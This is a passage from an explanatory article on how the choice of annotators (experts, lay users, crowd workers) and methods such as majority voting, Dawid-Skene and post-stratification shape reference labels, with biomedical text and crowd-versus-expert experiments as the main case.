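# Expertise and representativeness in annotator pools, with biomedical text as the main case

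## How the choice of annotators settles what counts as correct

In machine learning, annotation means attaching labels or ratings to examples, such as marking a sentence as a complaint or one chatbot answer as better than another. Annotators may be doctors, students, staff of a contracting firm, or crowd workers, who take small paid jobs through an online marketplace. Developers use the labels both to train models and to test them. In reinforcement learning with human feedback, a standard method for shaping a chatbot's behaviour, annotators rank alternative answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a second model on those rankings and use it to score the chatbot's answers.

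An annotator pool is all the people who label or rate the items in a dataset. Their answers become the standard by which developers judge every later model, so choosing a different pool may change what counts as correct. Health text is a good example because physicians, pharmacists, patients and crowd workers have all labelled it.

### From posts to reference labels

A labelling project starts with items, such as several thousand social media posts about medicines. Its managers list the permitted labels and write guidelines on when each one applies. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) recommend a pilot round on a small batch with as many awkward cases as possible, because these expose gaps in the guidelines. Annotators then label the rest in batches. After each batch, the managers check the quality and, if it is too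 low, retrain annotators or rewrite the guidelines.

Two or more annotators usually label each item, and they sometimes disagree. Most datasets store only one answer per item, so somebody has to reduce the individual labels to a reference label (also called the gold standard), which everyone who uses the dataset will take as correct. One method is a majority vote. Another, slower method is adjudication, in which the annotators discuss the disagreement or a further annotator decides. Among the papers that Klie and colleagues reviewed and to which this step applied, 34% reported a majority vote and 14% a skilled annotator's decision, while 46% gave no method.

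Some projects combine the two. *Promoting Reproducible Research for Characterizing Nonmedical Use of Medications Through Data Annotation* describes a collection of tweets about the misuse of prescription drugs, labelled by three trained experts. Every tweet got at least two labels. If a tweet had three, the majority label was used. A fourth annotator settled the remaining disagreements, so when a tweet had only two labels and they differed, that person's reading became the reference label.

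The choice of annotators can greatly affect how a post is labeled, as an invented example shows. A project is looking for posts that report side effects, and one post reads "day 3 on sertraline and i'm a zombie" (sertraline is a common antidepressant). Five pharmacists and five social media users without medical training label it. Four of the pharmacists say it reports a side effect, but only two of the lay users do.

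| Pool | Yes votes | Reference label by majority |
|---|---|---|
| Five pharmacists | 4 of 5 | Side effect |
| Five lay users | 2 of 5 | No side effect |
| All ten | 6 of 10 | Side effect |

The post is the same in every row, but a model that answers "no side effect" is wrong if the project hired pharmacists and right if it hired lay users. If the project hires both, a vote of six to four produces the same "yes" as a vote of ten to nil, and the four dissenting votes disappear from the record. If the two groups kept voting at these rates in a much larger pool, the majority answer would be "yes" once pharmacists made up more than a quarter of it. If the two groups' majorities differ on 15 of every 100 posts in a test set, a model that reproduces the pharmacists' answers perfectly scores 100% against the pharmacists' labels and 85% against the lay users' labels.

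Alvaro, Miyao and Collier (2017) built *TwiMed*, a collection of sentences about 30 drugs, half from Twitter and half from PubMed, a database of biomedical research papers. To choose annotators, they gave 20 sentences of each kind to three pharmacists, two active social media users and a native speaker of English, and asked which sentences mentioned a drug together with a related disease or symptom. The social media users averaged 85% correct on tweets, compared with 70% for the pharmacists. The pharmacists did slightly better on research papers, at 78% to 75%.

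The answer key came largely from the candidates themselves, so this result does not prove that each group is best on its own kind of text. Alvaro and colleagues took the majority view of the six candidates and the first author, and gave extra weight to the social media users on tweets and to the pharmacists on research papers. This built part of the result into the key. There were also only 20 sentences of each kind, so a single answer moves a score by five points. The researchers then hired two pharmacists, passing over a social media user with a higher total score than one of them, because they expected the next stage (marking the exact drugs, diseases and symptoms) to need subject knowledge. That was a reasonable decision, but it means that the published labels include only those on which these two pharmacists agreed.

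### What agreement can and cannot show

Project managers commonly check their labels by measuring inter-annotator agreement, that is, how often annotators give the same item the same label. A raw percentage flatters them, because two people who guess will sometimes match. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two annotators, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

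Suppose two annotators label 100 posts. Both say yes to 40, both say no to 40, and they split on the other 20, with each the lone yes on ten. Observed agreement is 0.8. Each annotator said yes to half the posts. If they had labelled at random at that rate, both would have said yes a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5) and both would have said no another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the pair achieved, which here is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

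There is no general answer to whether 0.6 is good enough. Klie and colleagues point out that cut-offs such as those in a popular 1977 scale, which would call 0.6 "moderate", have no theoretical foundation. For comparison, Zolnoori, Fung and colleagues (2019), in *The PsyTAR dataset*, report a kappa of 0.78 for annotators labelling side effects, withdrawal symptoms and the like in 6,009 sentences from patients' online reviews of four psychiatric drugs.

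For ratings on a numerical scale, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in the ratings that comes from one source, such as the items or the raters. An ICC of 0.7 for items means that 70% of the variance comes from differences between the items and the other 30% comes from the raters and noise.

All these statistics describe a particular pool. Five lay annotators might all read "zombie" as a joke about a bad night's sleep when the writer meant emotional numbness from the drug. They would agree perfectly and all be wrong. High agreement is evidence of reliability, meaning that similar people with the same instructions would probably produce similar labels. Validity, whether the labels capture what they are supposed to capture, needs evidence from outside the pool, such as the writer's own account. James (2026) adds in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide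 to agreement measures, that groups of similar experts may agree closely while amplifying their shared biases.

In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation*, Kellert, Kondury and colleagues (2026) had four annotators score answers that people in Ecuador and Peru gave to questions about COVID-19, using official health guidance as the standard. The ICC was 0.337 for the question and only 0.011 for the annotator, from which they conclude that disagreement comes from the task far more than from the raters. The ICCs don't establish this, because the figure for questions largely reflects that some questions drew better answers than others, which would have happened even if the raters had agreed on everything. The figure for annotators measures only whether some raters were more generous overall than others. All four raters were also undergraduates aged 19 to 22 at the same American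 university, a limitation that Kellert and colleagues acknowledge, so the study doesn't show how nurses in Peru or Kichwa-speaking patients in Ecuador would have scored the same answers.

Annotators sometimes agree because their managers selected them for agreement. OpenAI's researchers recruited annotators for InstructGPT, an early model they trained to follow instructions. According to Coyne (2026) in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, they counted it against candidates if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. The researchers openly wanted annotators who would apply the researchers' own preferences, so the filter suited its purpose. However, high agreement in such a pool is not evidence that anyone else would agree.

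### What an annotator may bring

Subject knowledge is the most familiar qualification. Domain experts, unlike lay annotators, have training or professional practice in the subject of the text. A pharmacist reading the sertraline post knows that drowsiness is a recognised side effect of the drug.

Lived experience is knowledge that comes from having a condition or belonging to the community a text concerns. Someone who has taken an antidepressant may recognise "zombie" at once without knowing any pharmacology. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a framework for documenting crowd work, cites a study in which people with ties to Chicago communities and graduate students of social work, who were trained for the task, annotated the same kind of material. The two groups' labels diverged significantly, so the groups can't be treated as interchangeable, though the divergence alone doesn't show which group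 read the material correctly. *CrowdWorkSheets* also warns that relevant experience does not always follow demographic lines. A project that needs people who have taken antidepressants should therefore ask about antidepressant use rather than recruit by age or sex.

Annotators can also qualify by belonging to the target population, the people whose judgement the labels should represent. This requires no insight. A retired bus driver, for example, qualifies for a survey of what adults find offensive just by being an adult. Knowledge or experience can make one person's answer valuable by itself, but membership counts only when enough members take part, in roughly the right proportions.

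Research papers tend to use the word "expert" without distinguishing between these qualifications. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of machine-learning publications, found that they often leave expertise undefined, and that some use the word for lived experience or even for gold-standard labels by unknown annotators. The annotators behind a dataset with "expert annotations" may therefore have almost any of these qualifications, or none. Reading ability and familiarity with the type of text also matter. In the *TwiMed* test, the weakest pharmacist had trouble reading English. The native speaker, who was not an active social media user, found the tweets hard to understand and marked only 7 of the 40 sentences as relevant, compared with 16 in the answer key.

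### Two kinds of question

The qualification a project should pay for depends on the question its annotators are answering. Some questions have a factual answer. For example, the writer of the sertraline post either was or was not describing an effect of the drug, even if no annotator can be certain which. Other questions are about people's judgments, such as whether a reply to that writer sounds kind or whether a leaflet is clear. For those, the project should measure how opinions vary.

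Coyne concludes from this distinction that questions of fact call for annotators with some relevant knowledge, that agreement is a sensible check on them, and that a single yes or no can be defensible. If the aim is to learn a community's views, the default is a pool that represents the community, and a percentage is better than a yes or no. Agreement scores are then inappropriate, since a population shouldn't be expected to be unanimous. A six-to-four vote is a shaky "yes" to a question of fact, but in a survey of views it is a finding of 60%, although a pool that is half pharmacists doesn't represent any real population.

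Coyne notes that often only people in the relevant position can anticipate whether something will do harm, even though this is a question of fact. The rule "experts for facts, the public for opinions" is therefore a little too simple. Such a question calls for a diverse pool, with a wide range of relevant differences, but not necessarily a representative one, whose make-up matches the population's. Coyne also gives a reason for representative pools that is unrelated to accuracy. On contested matters, a representative group may have some standing to decide simply because of who its members are.

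The wording of a task can also move it from one kind to the other. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and gave each group the same 200 Twitter posts. They measured agreement with a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Agreement was low, at 0.20, in the group asked whether they personally felt each post was hateful. It was 0.78 in the group asked whether each post met the criteria for hate speech and given detailed guidelines, and 0.15 in the group asked the same question about criteria with only a short definition.

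So the detailed guidelines produced the second group's agreement, but that agreement was about how to apply a rule somebody else had written. It is no evidence that the rule describes hatefulness well. Similarly, a guideline for side effects that told annotators to count any unpleasant feeling the writer links to a drug might well lead most of the lay users to answer "yes". Some of what looks like a gap in expertise probably comes from incomplete instructions, and improving those costs much less than hiring a pharmacist.

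### Disagreement as error and as information

On the older view, every item has one correct label, so when annotators disagree, someone has made a mistake. The remedy is better training, or more votes so that the errors cancel out, which happens only under certain mathematical conditions. The newer view, perspectivism, is that variation between annotators can itself be information worth keeping. In its weak form, researchers preserve the individual labels in the dataset. In its strong form, they also build the different perspectives into the model and its outputs. Some researchers prefer the term "human label variation" because, as *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) explains, "disagreement" can imply that at least one person is mistaken.

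Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, argue that the older practice conflates two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose labels are far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but is not necessarily prejudiced or careless. They may know more about the text than everyone else in the pool, in which case the average needs correcting.

Once a project stops treating agreement as the mark of quality, it needs another way to tell a minority view from a mistake, because a tired annotator clicking at random also gives answers far from the average. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest control items on which no reasonable person could differ, or checks on whether annotators give the same answer twice. Cost is another obstacle. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative spread of opinion on each item takes dozens if not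 hundreds of annotators, and they cite one project that collected judgements from 641 people but covered only 15 examples.

Perspectivists can accept that some opinions count more than others on some tasks. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range from "democratic" to "expert-driven" labelling, and consider it unreasonable to use people without medical training where a task requires medical knowledge. But domain experts can also disagree in ways worth recording. The two pharmacists who labelled the *TwiMed* sentences repeatedly disagreed about whether something was a disease or a symptom. In one tweet, for example, "steroid induced psychosis" could be labelled as either. In such cases the pharmacists picked the same medical concept and differed only over its category. When Alvaro and colleagues merged the two categories, the share of the first pharmacist's labels on tweets that the second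 one matched rose to 82%, from 51% for diseases and 77% for symptoms. The pharmacists had not made many more mistakes with separate categories; they disagreed more mainly because the scheme required a distinction that medicine does not make cleanly, and a majority vote would have hidden that.

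## What theory says about skill, numbers and diversity

A project that needs labels can often afford either a few domain experts or many lay annotators. For questions of fact, the oldest mathematical guide to that choice is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. The theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of picking the correct answer, and that the voters' errors are independent. Under these assumptions, a majority vote becomes more likely to be correct as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%.

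### A few experts or many lay annotators

A majority of three is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

P(majority right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For three experts who are each right 85% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.614 + 0.325 = 0.939, or 93.9%. For fifteen lay annotators who are each right 65% of the time, adding the probabilities of every outcome with at least eight correct votes gives 88.7%. Voting raises the lay annotators' accuracy by almost 24 points and the experts' by about 9, but the lay annotators are still less accurate. It takes 25 of them to match the three experts, so on these figures experts are the less expensive way to reach that accuracy unless one costs more than about eight times as much as a lay annotator.

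If annotators choosing between two labels are wrong more often than right, adding more of them makes the majority vote less accurate. When there are more than two labels and the most popular one wins, each annotator only has to pick the correct label more often than any single wrong one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), so being right 40% of the time could be enough in a choice among four.

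### How shared errors shrink a pool

Annotators may not be independent even if managers stop them from conferring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that votes cast in secret still correlate if they have common causes, such as the same misleading evidence or the same training. In a labelling project, every annotator reads the same post and the same guidelines, so a confusing phrase in either will mislead many of them at once.

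A formula from survey statistics shows the cost. Let r be the average correlation between two annotators' errors. Then n annotators are worth

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the derivation. The average of n independent votes has variance p(1 − p)/n. If every pair of votes has correlation r, the covariances between them multiply this by 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective number is how many independent votes would have given the same, larger variance.

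Fifteen annotators with a correlation of 0.2 are therefore worth 15/3.8, or about four, independent annotators. A hundred are worth 4.8, and adding more can never raise the figure above 1/r, which is five. *RoPoLL* (2026) uses this ceiling to argue for panels of only three LLM judges, which are large language models that rate outputs in place of people.

Studies have found high error correlations between LLM judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt had an average error correlation of 0.36, which makes them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. That panel still beat each of its members, but the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) did not meaningfully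 beat their best member on any dataset. Pharmacists who learned from the same textbooks probably make some of the same mistakes too, though people may well be less alike than language models.

The effective number describes the average of the errors, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that even for this average it is exact only if all the judges' errors have the same variance. It does not directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. Calculating that accuracy requires knowing which items the annotators get wrong together.

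Suppose the fifteen lay annotators are labelling posts about side effects. On the 70% of posts that are plainly worded, each annotator is right 80% of the time. The other 30% use slang like "zombie", and on those each is right only 30% of the time. Each annotator is still right 65% of the time overall, but their errors have a correlation of about 0.23. The majority is right on 99.6% of the plain posts and 5% of the slang ones, or 71% overall, compared with 88.7% if errors were independent. Adding more annotators like these moves the total towards 70%, because the majority ends up right on every plain post and wrong on every slang one. The experts' 93.9% also assumes independent errors.

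In voting theory, diversity among annotators is useful because people with different backgrounds tend to make their mistakes on different items, so others' correct votes can outweigh one person's error. Diversity helps even if the annotators are all equally accurate.

### Giving better annotators more weight

Mixing experts with lay annotators can lower accuracy if every vote counts the same. If two lay annotators join an expert who is right 85% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 80.9% of the time, because the two lay annotators can outvote the expert.

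The remedy is to weight the votes. If errors are independent and each annotator's accuracy p is known, the best weight is

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits this result to Nitzan and Paroush (1982). The result follows from Bayes' rule. A vote from someone who is right 85% of the time multiplies the odds of the answer they chose by 0.85/0.15, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition.

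The expert's weight is 1.73 (in natural logarithms) and a lay annotator's is 0.62. Two lay annotators who agree have a combined weight of 1.24, so the expert should overrule them, but three who agree have 1.86 and should overrule the expert. With these weights, an expert and three lay annotators are right 85.5% of the time. The lay annotators no longer reduce accuracy, but they add only half a percentage point to what the expert achieves alone.

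### Estimating skill without an answer key

Projects rarely know how accurate their annotators are, because measuring accuracy requires the answers they are trying to find. Dawid and Skene proposed a way around this in 1979. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) recounts that their original problem was medical, estimating patients' true responses from recorded answers.

Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person uses each label for each true answer. For a yes-or-no question it has two independent entries, the share of true side effects the annotator marks "yes" and the share of other posts the annotator also marks "yes". The algorithm estimates these tables and the answers together:

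1. Start with a provisional probability for each possible answer to each item. The usual choice is the share of votes, so if three of five annotators said "yes", the probability of "yes" is 0.6.
2. Treat these probabilities as if they were the truth, and use them to calculate each annotator's confusion matrix and how common each answer is overall. An item with a probability of 0.6 counts as six-tenths of a "yes" and four-tenths of a "no".
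3. Recalculate each item's probabilities. For each possible answer, multiply its overall frequency by the rate at which each annotator gives the label they gave when that answer is true. Then rescale the results so that they add up to one.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The third step can overturn a majority vote. Suppose the algorithm estimates that 40% of posts report a side effect. A pharmacist marks "yes" on 90% of those posts and 10% of the rest, while two lay annotators each mark "yes" on 50% and 5%, respectively. On the "zombie" post, the pharmacist says "yes" and both lay annotators say "no".

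- Side effect: 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.090
- No side effect: 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.054

The probability of a side effect is 0.090/(0.090 + 0.054), or about 62%, even though two of the three annotators voted "no". Their votes are weak evidence because these two miss half of all side effects. A "yes" from either would have been strong evidence, since they rarely report a side effect that isn't there. A single accuracy score per person would combine missed side effects and false reports. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when annotators have different patterns of error, which is when it does better than a majority vote.

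*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the model's two main assumptions: annotators behave the same way throughout, and their errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes that the model also ignores the difficulty of individual items. The slang posts break the independence assumption because the lay annotators make the same mistakes on them. A later model called GLAD adds a difficulty score for each item, but a hard item, on which people guess, is different from a misleading one, on which they confidently agree on the wrong answer.

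The votes alone also can't show which hidden answer means "yes" and which means "no". Swapping the two throughout the hidden answers, and adjusting every annotator's table to match, would leave the model's fit to the votes unchanged. *BayesPath* (2026), which applies the method to microscope slides of tissue, avoids this problem by starting from a separate estimate of what each slide shows. A project that starts from vote shares assumes that the majority is usually right.

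### When guesses differ

Some annotators give numbers instead of labels, such as an estimate of how many days a patient's symptoms lasted. If the project averages their guesses, an exact identity connects the crowd's error to its diversity:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − variance of the guesses

Suppose the symptoms lasted 10 days and three annotators guess 6, 9 and 18. Their average is 11, so the crowd's squared error is 1. The individual squared errors are 16, 1 and 64, which average 27, and the variance of the guesses around 11 is 26. The crowd's squared error always equals the average individual squared error minus the variance, here 27 − 26 = 1. Since a variance can't be negative, the crowd never does worse than its members do on average, though it may do worse than its best member.

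*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) explains that the average individual error and the variance both depend on the same guesses, so nobody can raise one and hold the other fixed. The equation therefore doesn't imply that a project should seek out varied guesses, though variety helps when it comes from people who err in opposite directions. If the third annotator guesses 24 instead of 18, the variance rises from 26 to 62, but the average individual error rises from 27 to 71, so the crowd's squared error rises from 1 to 9.

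### Can diversity beat ability?

Hong and Page (2004) made a bolder claim in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They reported that a randomly selected team of problem solvers outperformed a team of the individually best ones, a result now known as "diversity trumps ability". Their evidence was a computer simulation and a theorem.

*Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (Grim, Singer and colleagues, 2019) describes and repeats the simulation. Solvers try to reach a high point on a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random height from 1 to 100. Each solver is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 12. A solver with the list 4, 12, 5 looks four steps ahead and moves there if that point is higher, then tries twelve steps, then five, and continues round the list until no move helps. In a team, each solver starts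 where the last one got stuck. Over 1,000 random rings, teams of the nine best solvers reached an average height of 92.53, while teams of nine random solvers reached 94.82. The random team won 97.6% of the time. The best solvers on any one ring are nearly identical (on one ring, all nine had both 4 and 12 in their lists), so they get stuck in the same places.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both parts in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She showed that the theorem was false as stated, using a counterexample in which two points have the same height, and that it proves very little once corrected. The theorem assumes that no solver ever makes things worse, that even the best solver sometimes gets stuck, and that whenever the team is below the top, some solver in the pool can improve its position. Given these assumptions, the whole pool working together must always reach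 the top.

The theorem also allows unlimited copies of each solver. Thompson's example has six distinct solvers. Fifty drawn at random almost certainly include all six, while the best fifty out of 10,000 random draws are all copies of the best solver and do no better than one copy. So the "diverse" team wins because it contains everyone, including the best solver. This has no bearing on hiring, where each applicant can be hired only once. Romaniega reaches the same conclusion about the theorem and adds that, under its assumptions, the random team always agrees unanimously on the correct answer.

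Thompson's criticism of the simulation is weaker. Thompson built teams that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, found that they did worse than the median random team, and concluded that randomness was responsible for the result. But that measure compares lists position by position, so 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 count as completely different even though they contain the same numbers. Grim and colleagues instead built teams whose lists covered as many different numbers as possible, and these teams clearly beat random ones. So variety, if measured sensibly, does seem to produce the simulation's result.

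The more serious objection is that the "best" solvers in the simulation are lucky rather than expert. On a ring of random heights, doing well does not predict how a solver will do on the next ring. A pharmacist who reads one post about sertraline well, by contrast, will probably read the next one well too. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring heights similar, skill began to carry over from one ring to another, and teams of the best solvers overtook random teams. Their lead was small (0.760 to 0.756 at one setting) and disappeared when solvers could choose from a wider range of numbers. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which also replicated the models, judged them inadequate for weighing diversity against ability.

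Even if the simulation were beyond dispute, it would apply to only a few stages of annotation. Its solvers take turns working on a problem, and all of them recognise a better answer as soon as someone finds it. Adjudicating by discussion and drafting guidelines are somewhat similar, since one person who knows the slang can explain it to the others. Independent voting is different because a lone annotator who understands "zombie" is outvoted.

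### When the question is what a population thinks

The results on voting all assume a correct answer that does not depend on who votes. If a project asks what share of adults would call a text harmful, the only fact to estimate is that percentage, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on who is in the pool rather than on the annotators' skill.

Suppose that 80% of a pool is under 40, compared with 50% of the target population. Suppose also that 30% of younger people and 50% of older people call a text harmful.

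- Pool: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 50% = 34%
- Target population: 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 50% = 40%

The six-point gap is coverage bias, the error that results when a pool under-represents or leaves out people whose answers differ. It equals the shortfall in older annotators (30 points) times the difference between the groups' answers (20 points), so there is no bias if either is zero.

The number of annotators does not appear in that calculation, so hiring more of them from the same source can't reduce the bias, only the random error. With 100 annotators, the 95% margin of error is about nine points, and the range around 34% includes the true figure of 40%. With 10,000 annotators, the margin is about one point, and the project would wrongly rule out the true figure.

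Survey researchers correct for this with post-stratification. They divide the respondents into groups and weight each person by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. A younger annotator gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and an older one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. In a pool of 100, the 24 younger people who said "harmful" count as 15 and the 10 older ones as 25, so the weighted share who said "harmful" is 40%.

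The correction costs precision, because half of the estimate now depends on 20 people. The usual formula for the effective number of equally weighted respondents is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares:

100² / (80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5²) = 10,000 / 156.25 = 64

The project paid for 100 annotators but got the precision of 64. If only five of the 100 had been older, each would have needed a weight of 10, and the effective number would have been 19. If none had been older, weighting could not have made up for their missing answers.

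Weighting also assumes that the older annotators in the pool answer as older people in general would. Older people who do crowd work may differ from other older people in ways that affect their answers, and weighting would then amplify unrepresentative opinions. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, therefore recommend weighting on characteristics that influence both who becomes an annotator and how they annotate. They add that annotators sometimes give false details about themselves.

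### Copying labels to balance the training data

The same researchers adapted post-stratification to model training. Their method, PAIR (Population-Aligned Instance Replication), copies the labels of under-represented groups until the groups' shares match the population's. It multiplies the same weights by a constant that brings them close to whole numbers, then rounds them. In the example above, multiplying by 1.6 turns the weights into 1 and 4. Each older annotator's label then appears four times in the training data, which makes 80 labels from each age group.

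Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR on 3,000 tweets with simulated annotators. For each tweet, they started with the share of real annotators who had called it offensive. They then made half the simulated annotators less likely to call it offensive and half more likely, by between 5 and 30 percentage points. A balanced dataset had six labels per tweet from each type. One skewed dataset had six from the less sensitive type and three from the more sensitive type, and another had nine and three. In the first skewed dataset, PAIR copied the three labels from the more sensitive type to restore a balance of six to six. They trained RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, on each dataset.

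The study measured calibration as the gap between the model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of people who called it offensive. Models trained on either skewed dataset were worse calibrated than those trained on balanced data, and the difference grew as the two types of annotator differed more. The second skewed dataset had as many labels as the balanced one, so quantity did not make up for the skew. PAIR restored calibration to roughly the level achieved with balanced data.

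The F1 score, a common measure of how well a model's yes-or-no answers match the labels, barely differed between the datasets. This makes sense because a change from 40% to 34% matters when estimating the percentage, but both figures become "no" when a model must give a single answer. A project that checks only such scores could miss coverage bias.

For hate speech, PAIR did not improve either measure across the full set of tweets. Only about 17% of those labels were positive, and the researchers suspect that having so few positives masked the effect. Results looked more promising on just the tweets that had split the original annotators fairly evenly.

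The study is a fair test of PAIR's mechanics, but it can't show how well PAIR works on real annotator pools, because the simulated groups differed only in annotator type and the researchers knew everyone's type. Copying also adds no new opinions, so if three people stand in for six, their individual quirks count twice.

### What each result depends on

| Result | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Condorcet's theorem | Annotators are right more often than wrong, and their errors are independent |
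| Effective number | Annotators' errors vary by similar amounts, and r reflects how often they err together |
| Weight of log(p/(1 − p)) | Errors are independent, and each annotator's accuracy is known |
| Dawid-Skene | Annotators behave consistently, their errors are independent given the true answer, and the starting guess is mostly right |
| Squared-error identity | Always true, but variety helps only if errors point in different directions |
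| Hong and Page's theorem | Everyone recognises an improvement, and someone can always offer one |
| Post-stratification and PAIR | The people in each group of the pool answer like the rest of that group, and the population shares are known |

The assumption that annotators make errors independently is the one most likely to fail unnoticed, because people who share an error agree, and agreement looks like skill. Suppose eight lay annotators and two pharmacists label 100 posts for side effects. All ten correctly label 70 plainly worded posts, half of which report a side effect. The other 30 posts describe side effects in slang, and all eight lay annotators label them "no" while both pharmacists correctly label them "yes".

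When scored against the majority, the lay annotators get 100% and the pharmacists 70%, although the pharmacists' true score is 100% and the lay annotators' is 70%. A cut-off of 75% agreement, like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, would remove both pharmacists.

Dawid-Skene does no better here. It starts by giving each slang post a 20% chance of reporting a side effect, since two of the ten annotators said so. After one round of calculation that chance falls to about one in a million, and the algorithm estimates that the pharmacists often mark side effects where there are none. Checking a few slang posts against answers from outside the pool, for example from the people who wrote the posts, would expose the mistake.

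When a project is measuring what a population thinks, annotators in the minority belong in the pool whether or not they are right. In the age example, most of the pool says that the text is not harmful, but 30% of the younger annotators and 50% of the older ones disagree. Any rule that marks people down for disagreeing with the majority will therefore penalize a larger share of the older group. If the project dropped everyone who disagreed, older people's share of the pool would shrink from 20% to 15%, and the estimated share of people who find the text harmful would fall to zero. Post-stratification would have given each of the dropped older annotators a weight of 2.5.

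## Experiments comparing experts and lay annotators on biomedical text

Whether fifteen lay annotators can replace a physician depends on how often the physician and each lay annotator are right, and how often the lay annotators are wrong on the same items. Theory can't settle this, so researchers have tried to measure it on several biomedical tasks, usually by asking crowd workers to label text that experts have also labelled. Most of these studies use the experts' labels as the answer key, so the crowd's score measures only its agreement with the experts.

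### Finding diseases and sorting phrases

In *Microtask Crowdsourcing for Disease Mention Annotation in PubMed Abstracts*, Good, Nanis and Su (2014) asked crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to highlight every disease in 593 research abstracts that experts had already labelled using guidelines of nearly 1,000 words. The researchers wrote simpler instructions with animated examples for the workers. Of the 346 people who took a qualification test, 145 passed and went on to label abstracts. They began with four practice abstracts, and after each one they saw which diseases they had missed or wrongly marked.

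Fifteen workers labelled each of the other abstracts, and the researchers kept a phrase if enough workers had highlighted exactly the same words. Keeping every phrase that at least one worker marked gave 98% recall (the share of phrases in the experts' key that the crowd found) but only 44% precision (the share of the crowd's phrases that were in the key). Requiring all fifteen to agree raised precision to 98% but cut recall to 27%. Requiring six to agree gave the best balance, with 86% precision, 88% recall and an F1 score, which combines the two, of 0.872.

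A single worker per abstract would have scored about 0.78. Eight workers reached 0.87, and adding seven more barely raised the score, as one would expect if the workers' errors were correlated. The job took nine days and cost $573.60.

Some of the crowd's remaining "errors" are debatable. In one sentence, 13 of the 15 workers highlighted "febrile convulsions". This counted as an error because the experts had not marked it, although they had marked a very similar phrase in another abstract. Good and colleagues also trained a model on each set of labels. On a separate test set, the model trained on the crowd's labels scored 0.739, and the one trained on the experts' labels scored 0.785. The test set followed the experts' conventions, which favored the model trained on their labels even where both readings were reasonable.

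Sorting text by its role in a paper seems to require even less medical knowledge. In *CODA-19* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), nine crowd workers read each of 10,966 abstracts on coronavirus research and sorted the phrases into background, purpose, method, finding or other. On a sample of 129 abstracts, the majority vote matched a physician's labels 82.2% of the time. A second expert, a computer scientist, matched them 85.0% of the time. The crowd's closeness to this expert is therefore little evidence about the value of medical training, but it does show that one careful person without such training could do slightly better than nine crowd workers.

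Some of the same researchers repeated the task in 2023 with 200 newer abstracts and the same physician, and the crowd did much worse (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024, *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*). They collected 20 labels per phrase through each of two web interfaces, and majority votes matched the physician only 48% and 44% of the time. Most individual workers were right on 20% to 30% of phrases, hardly better than picking one of the five categories at random.

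The researchers screened workers in much the same way in both years. In 2020 they also discarded the labels of workers they removed for poor work, but doing the same in 2023 raised the better majority vote to only 52%. They reached 81.5% only by also using a version of the Dawid-Skene method that estimates a single accuracy for each worker. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, scored 83.6%, and a doctoral student in informatics scored 85.9%. The best combination of GPT-4 and the crowd reached 87.5%.

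So having several people label each item can't compensate for annotators who don't read the text. A good result from one crowd is also weak evidence that another will do well, even on the same marketplace with the same instructions.

### Deciding whether a sentence expresses a relation

Recognising that a sentence presents one thing as the cause of another, or a drug as a treatment for a disease, appears to require more medical knowledge. Dumitrache, Aroyo and Welty (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Ground Truth for Medical Relation Extraction*, tested this on 975 sentences from PubMed. Each contained two terms that a medical database lists as related. The experts were third-year medical students who had just taken a national licensing examination. One student judged each sentence, at a cost of about $2.00, while 15 crowd workers labelled it for a total of $0.66. (The paper describes the crowd's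 cost as two-thirds of the experts', but on these figures it is one third.)

The researchers did not use a simple majority vote. Workers could choose several relations from a list of twelve, or "other" or "none", and each relation then received a score:

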